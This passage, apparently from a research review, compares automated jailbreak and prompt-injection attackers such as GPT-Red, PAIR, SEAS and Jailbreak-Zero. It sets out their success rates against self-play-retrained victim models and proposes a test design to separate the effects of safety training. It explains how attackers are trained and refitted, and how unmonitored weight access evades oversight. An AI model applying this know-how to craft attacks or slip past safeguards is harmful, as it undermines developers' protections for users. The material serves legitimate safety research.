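| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% → 80% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76% → 66% | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% |

PAIR kept between 50% and 61% of its success rate, while X-Teaming kept between 70% and 91%. The attacker in the game sent single prompts, so the victims may have learned little about resisting attacks spread over a long conversation. All three attacks can adapt their prompts to the new victim, but Liu and colleagues didn't train an attacker's weights on the finished victim. Their results are good tests of whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar methods, but they don't show how well an attacker trained against the finished victim would do.

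Self-play, in which the attacker keeps changing as the victim trains, produced a safer victim than training on a fixed set of attacks. On a set of difficult jailbreak prompts, the 14B model gave harmful replies 74.2% of the time before this training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks, and 37.2% after self-play. It still answered 96% of the harmless requests in XSTest, about as many as before. The drop was larger for a Llama 3.1 model that started with its refusals removed, which answered 99% of harmless prompts that looked like attacks before self-play and 81% after.

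Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed victim used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play.

*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a related design in which the attacker and victim are separate models. The attacker starts as DeepSeek-R1 and is given strategies that GPT-4o extracted from jailbreak papers. It then learns from both its failures and its successes, while the victim trains to resist it. Starting from published strategies makes early successes easier to find, but may steer the search towards known kinds of attack.

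### GPT-Red and successive OpenAI models

Wallace and colleagues used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, their prompt-injection attacker. They trained it alongside many different victims, because attackers that faced only one often ended up using a narrow class of attacks. The final training run used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training.

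In a smaller self-play experiment, the attacker's success fell when the victim learned to resist a strategy and rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against any given version of the victim. The victims also improved, and ended up more robust on held-out tests than victims trained against a fixed attacker.

The main result for GPT-5.6 comes from an exercise that neither it nor GPT-Red had trained on. GPT-Red attacked each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and could query the model and revise its attack. Its average success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% on GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also reran attacks that people had written for a public competition, and none genuinely succeeded on GPT-5.6.

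GPT-5.6 resisted a smaller share of attacks on harder tests. The researchers had trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On tests that included these stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors account for some of the failures, but GPT-5.6 clearly did not resist more than 96% of attacks on every test.

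The success rate below 4% is for an attacker that could adapt its prompts but had not been retrained against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers, so a version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 might succeed more often, but they don't report such a test.

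The results are also only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. A model can resist many prompt injections by ignoring all instructions it finds in a web page or file, but to resist a jailbreak, it has to work out what a user really wants and whether the answer would be harmful. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks over several turns, and they don't give a comparable success rate for jailbreaks on GPT-5.6.

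OpenAI tested its own models here, and it had been training each new model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. The trend therefore shows progress against a family of attackers that the models had learned from. The success rate of Jailbreak-Zero's zero-shot jailbreaks also fell, from 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 70.5% on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But that attacker didn't adapt to either model, so the drop doesn't show how much harder the newer one would be for an attacker that trained against it.

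### Why the results are so far apart

The table lists the main results. The judges, targets and scoring rules differ between rows, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Study | Attacker | First result | Last result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Finished training before the victim's last retraining | 88.7% | 0.4% |
| Diao and colleagues | Unchanged | 54.9% | 3.1% |
| Diao and colleagues | Refitted to each victim | 88.2% | 92.9% |
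| Ge and colleagues | Trained on the previous victim | 29.7% | 10.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | PAIR on the 14B model, revising its prompts | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| Hu and colleagues | Zero-shot, unchanged | 21.1% | 13.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | Refitted to each victim | 48.4% | 39.4% |

Attack success depends heavily on whether the attacker has been refitted to the victim. In the SEAS grid, the success rate against the same victim can be 16.4% or 90.6%, depending on the attacker. Yun and colleagues measured their near-perfect defence rates with attackers that had not trained on the final victims.

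But refitting can't explain why the unchanged zero-shot attacker in Jailbreak-Zero kept 65% of its success rate while the unchanged attacker in SEAS kept only 6%. One likely reason is the range of the attacks. Gemma 3 27B can write long and varied prompts about anything a policy forbids, while the attackers in the study by Yun and colleagues wrote prompts of at most 20 tokens. It's much easier to train a victim to refuse a small set of similar prompts.

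The victims' earlier safety training probably matters too. The victims in SEAS and MART had little or no safety training at first, so the first rounds of retraining could remove many easy failures. Meta had already safety-trained the Llama model in Jailbreak-Zero, and its remaining weaknesses may have been harder to remove.

The method of safety training can also make a large difference. When Diao and colleagues trained the victim on one round of data, DPO cut harmful replies on the fixed test from 62.2% to 21.4%. After one pass of supervised training on the same data, the rate was 67.9%. If the safety training in Jailbreak-Zero was similarly weak, that alone could explain the small improvement. But supervised training has worked well in other studies, so the amount of data or the number of passes could also be the problem.

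Repeated rounds of attack and retraining make the victim safer, and not only because they supply more data. When Diao and colleagues trained a copy of the original victim on the data from all three rounds at once, it gave harmful replies to 26.8% of the fixed test prompts, compared with 7.0% for the victim trained round by round. Hu and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to show whether the attacker's success would level off or keep falling.

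A victim's size doesn't reliably predict how well it resists attacks after retraining. The 65-billion-parameter victim in MART had a much lower final attack success rate than the 8-billion-parameter victim in SEAS, but MART's attacker was also trained with a weaker method. Among the three Qwen models in the Self-RedTeam tests, the largest didn't consistently improve the most.

The balance of skill and compute between attacker and victim may matter more. In Jailbreak-Zero, a 27-billion-parameter model attacked an 8-billion-parameter victim. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and attacked the newer GPT-5.6. None of the studies varied the attacker's and victim's budgets separately, so they can't show how much safety training offsets a given amount of attacker training.

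### A test that separates the three claims

A developer can separate the claims with two attackers and two victims. The developer trains the first attacker against the original victim. After retraining the victim, the developer trains a fresh copy of the same untrained attacker model against it, with the same number of prompts, replies and training steps. Both attackers then write new prompts for both victims.

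| | Original victim | Retrained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained on the original victim | A | B |
| Attacker trained on the retrained victim | C | D |

The drop from A to B shows how well safety training works against a resampled attacker. The difference between B and D shows what the attacker gains by refitting, and the difference between A and D shows how much safer the victim is once each attacker has had the same chance to adapt. C helps detect an attacker that is better or worse overall by chance.

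Suppose A is 50% and B is 10%. If D is 45%, safety training has mostly stopped the old attacker but barely slowed a new one. If D is 12%, the victim has become much harder to attack, at least for this kind of attacker and budget. A and B alone can't distinguish between the two cases.

The developer should also resample the zero-shot attacker on both victims, and replay two sets of old successful prompts, one that the victim trained on and one held back from training. The replayed prompts should be rerun on the original victim too, because some of them passed the first time by luck and would fail a rerun even if the victim hadn't changed. In the extreme case where every prompt has a 73% chance of drawing a harmful reply on each try, only 21% of the prompts that passed the all-five rule once would pass it again. The high transfer rates between models suggest that the real drop would be much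 smaller, but measuring it takes little effort.

A third victim, trained for the same number of steps on ordinary conversations alone, would show whether fine-tuning changes the results without any attack data. The developer should test all three victims on the same harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous, to see how much of any improvement comes from over-refusal.

The developer needs about 1,500 independent prompts for each pair of attacker and victim to reliably tell a success rate of 40% from one of 35%. Near-copies don't count as independent, so the total will be higher. Variation between training runs is probably the larger problem. Three retrained victims, each with its own refitted attacker, would give a rough estimate of that variation. The results also need a judge that wasn't used in training, and human checks in every cell of the table.

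Refitting may fail because too few prompts succeed against the retrained victim to provide training data. The developer should then also try refitting the old fine-tuned attacker, which may still find enough weaknesses to learn from. Its result belongs outside the table because its extra training makes comparison with the first attacker unfair. A separate attack that revises its prompts or uses several conversation turns would help catch weaknesses that this attacker model tends to miss.

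Finally, the developer should record the refitted attacker's success rate at several points in its training, along with the number of victim replies it has used by each point. Safety training may leave the final success rate unchanged but increase the number of replies the attacker needs, for example from 10,000 to 100,000 to reach 40%. That increase may stop most outsiders if they can reach the model only through a monitored service, but someone with their own copy of the weights can query it without being monitored.
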